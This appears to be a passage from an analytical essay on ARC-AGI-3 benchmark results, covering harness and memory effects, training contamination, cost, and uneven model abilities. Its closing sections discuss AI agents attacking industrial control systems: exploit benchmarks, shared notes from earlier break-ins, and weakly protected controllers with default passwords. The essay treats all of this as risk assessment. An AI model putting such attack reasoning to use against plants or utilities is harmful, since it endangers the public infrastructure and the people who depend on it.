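The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort, so the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting.

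The skill was in the model, since Astra's weights were the same in every run and a program that stores the model's reasoning can't work out the rules of a game. With the Standard harness, though, the model had to reconstruct much of its understanding from its notes before every move. The Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people, because human testers kept their memories throughout. For comparing different developers' models, the Standard harness is fairer, so Astra's 62.7% should be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

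Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports suspicions about the higher score, partly because a draft of OpenAI's announcement gave 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both figures, for different levels of effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better one. Reporting the best of six results makes a model look better, but the lowest of the six was still 96.7%.

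Some harnesses contain human skill. According to eWeek, Chollet objects that models do well only when people build elaborate scaffolds for them, and that the intelligence then belongs to those people. ARC Prize had researchers at Duke University build a harness around three public games, then tried it on others. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another.

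ARC Prize takes this as proof that engineered harnesses don't carry over to unfamiliar games, but the evidence is more mixed, because the game with the large improvement was apparently not among the three the researchers had worked on. Still, a strategy that greatly helps a model in one game and does nothing in the next is little evidence of general skill. The same doubt applies to Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, in which a software vendor reports that Opus 5 completed every level with its harness. The vendor presumably used the public games, which are easier and were available for its engineers to study.

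*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) is even stricter about comparisons, treating a game with a different description or without its images as a different environment, even if the rules are the same.

### Experience that the test doesn't count

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an agent takes in a game but not what it learned beforehand. Chollet's formula for learning efficiency includes both. Astra needed about half as many actions as people did, but it may have needed far more preparation, so the result does not show that it learns more efficiently by his formula.

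The preparation may even have included similar games. ARC Prize believes this happened with its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the test's usual colour for each number without being told the colours. A developer can ask a model to invent more puzzles of the same type and solve them, check the answers automatically, and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times if necessary.

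A developer could do something similar with invented games. ARC Prize deliberately made ARC-AGI-3's private games different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful. But outsiders can't check what Astra trained on.

Later results from ARC Prize suggest that skill at the older puzzles does not automatically carry over. The table gives results from October and November 2026.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
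| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |

Inkling 2 Small scored within two points of GPT-6.2 on the oldest test but almost nothing on the newest. It may have learned a type of puzzle rather than a general way to handle unfamiliar problems. It may also have reasoned well enough but lost track during long games. Differences between harnesses could explain part of the gap. At least three developers now have models that nearly complete the newest test, so Astra's result was not unique to OpenAI's software.

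Action counts also don't include cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while human testers cost about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. An attacker would care about that difference only if the target were worth little.

### Whether lessons last

OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest evidence of how much performance depends on memory. The ARC-AGI-3 software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the older history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI wanted to show that its model was better than its official score, but ARC Prize's results with Astra support the same conclusion about memory.

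This memory lasts for only one game. A model's weights do not change while it plays, so it loses what it worked out when the game ends unless someone saves it. Unlike a human intruder, who learns from each break-in, a model that has explored ten networks starts the eleventh with the same weights.

Saved notes can partly replace lasting memory. An attacker could give an agent notes from its earlier break-ins, and copies of the agent could share them. But in *AstroAgentBench*, such notes helped only when they supplied something the agent lacked. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure this kind of learning, because each game is new and independent of the others. Chollet's formula also leaves it out. For simplicity, he assumes that a system starts afresh on every task, but he notes that the formula could be extended.

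### Uneven abilities and unnoticed gaps

The leading models are still much better at some things than others. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, lists Astra's improvements on security tests, including a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the two models the same score on its general index. Astra did worse than its predecessor on customer service, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents.

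Comparing the two models is more informative than comparing Astra's scores on different tests, because one test may be harder than another. If a new model improves at hacking while getting worse at customer service, at least some of its progress is specific to particular kinds of work.

The contrast remained in November 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the machine-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In the same issue, he called AI remarkably bad at writing. A week later, in *AI #197*, he wrote that GPT-6.2 Astra was more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways. These are one experienced user's impressions, but they agree with the test results.

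Models are also unreliable at detecting when they lack the right answer. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer in these cases instead of declining to answer. According to Live Science, this rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for Astra at maximum effort.

An agent that can act is more likely to discover what it does not know. A model in Booz Allen's mock factory noticed its mistake because a screen had not changed, whereas Claude gave the GTG-1002 group credentials that did not work. Ignorance is obvious in ARC-AGI-3 because the player starts out knowing nothing about the game. It is harder to notice in a plant, where a model may recognise a type of pump and wrongly assume that this one works like the pumps in its training data.

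### Can language models close the gap?

Yann LeCun argues that an intelligent system needs an internal model of how the world responds to its actions, which it can use to plan, and that predicting text is a poor way to acquire one. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the late 1990s that neural networks generalise well to cases close to their training examples but badly to cases far from them. He wants to combine neural networks with programs that manipulate explicit symbols and rules.

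The ARC-AGI-3 results count against the strongest versions of both objections. Astra inferred how unfamiliar games would respond to its actions and used those inferences to plan. But the games have a small set of moves and follow fixed rules, while LeCun is mainly concerned with the continuous and unpredictable physical world. Marcus could claim some support from the runs in which Astra wrote its own planning programs, because a network that writes and uses symbolic programs is close to the combination he recommends. Whether the danger comes from the network alone or from the network and its programs makes little difference to someone defending a water plant.

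ARC Prize takes a position between the sceptics and the developers. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It considers Astra meaningful progress towards AGI, but not AGI itself, because the games are closed, predictable and much simpler than the real world. Earlier in the year, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argued that real tasks, like the games, require a system to handle novelty and ambiguity, plan and adapt. Both claims can be true, since a player who fails the games lacks something important, but one who passes may still lack other things. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related objection, that tests in Chollet's tradition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

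Developers expect better training to close the remaining gap. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may eventually date the creation of AGI to around that time, and perhaps to that model. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but progress has been fast. A test on which every leading model scored below 1% in March had a perfect score by November.

That record can also support the sceptics. Scores on the new test started close to zero even though models had become good at the older ones, and a system with general skill would have done well immediately. The most informative result will therefore be how well existing models do on the next unfamiliar kind of test before developers have had a chance to train for it.

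### Danger in a single domain

A system can be dangerous without general skill. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI, yet it was by far the best model in PLCBench at attacking simulated industrial processes. Memory settings probably lowered its ARC-AGI-3 score, but even if better settings had tripled it, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, it would have been only about 1.2%.

This can happen under Chollet's formula because enough priors or experience can produce great skill at a task without any ability to generalise. ARC Prize's paper gives two conditions for current reasoning models to automate a field: the model must already know enough about it, and there must be an exact way to check whether an attempt has worked. Breaking into computers meets both conditions, but industrial processes meet them only in part, since much of the knowledge is private and good simulators are harder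 to build.

The paper also overstates the difference between people and models when it says that human reasoning, unlike a model's, is not bound by knowledge of the domain. An intelligent person who has never heard of refrigeration would not know how to wreck a compressor either, though they might learn faster from a manual than a model would.

Practice helps an attacker less the more the target differs from the practice material. If a thousand small water utilities use the same controller with the same default password, a method that works on one will probably work on many others with little need to generalise. The attacker would have to work out much more during an attack on a chemical plant with its own control programs and safety systems. Narrow skill is therefore most dangerous to standardised, poorly protected equipment, while a system with general skill would also threaten plants unlike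 any it had practised on.

How much practice a model gets in a field depends on whether someone will pay for it. ARC Prize expects companies to invest first in fields where automation is profitable, because collecting knowledge and building ways to check answers are expensive. Many companies would like a model that can run a refinery, diagnose faults and recover from them, though few would pay to train one for sabotage. A model trained to run a refinery would learn how the process responds to changes and which states are dangerous, so an attacker who gained access to it would have less to learn.
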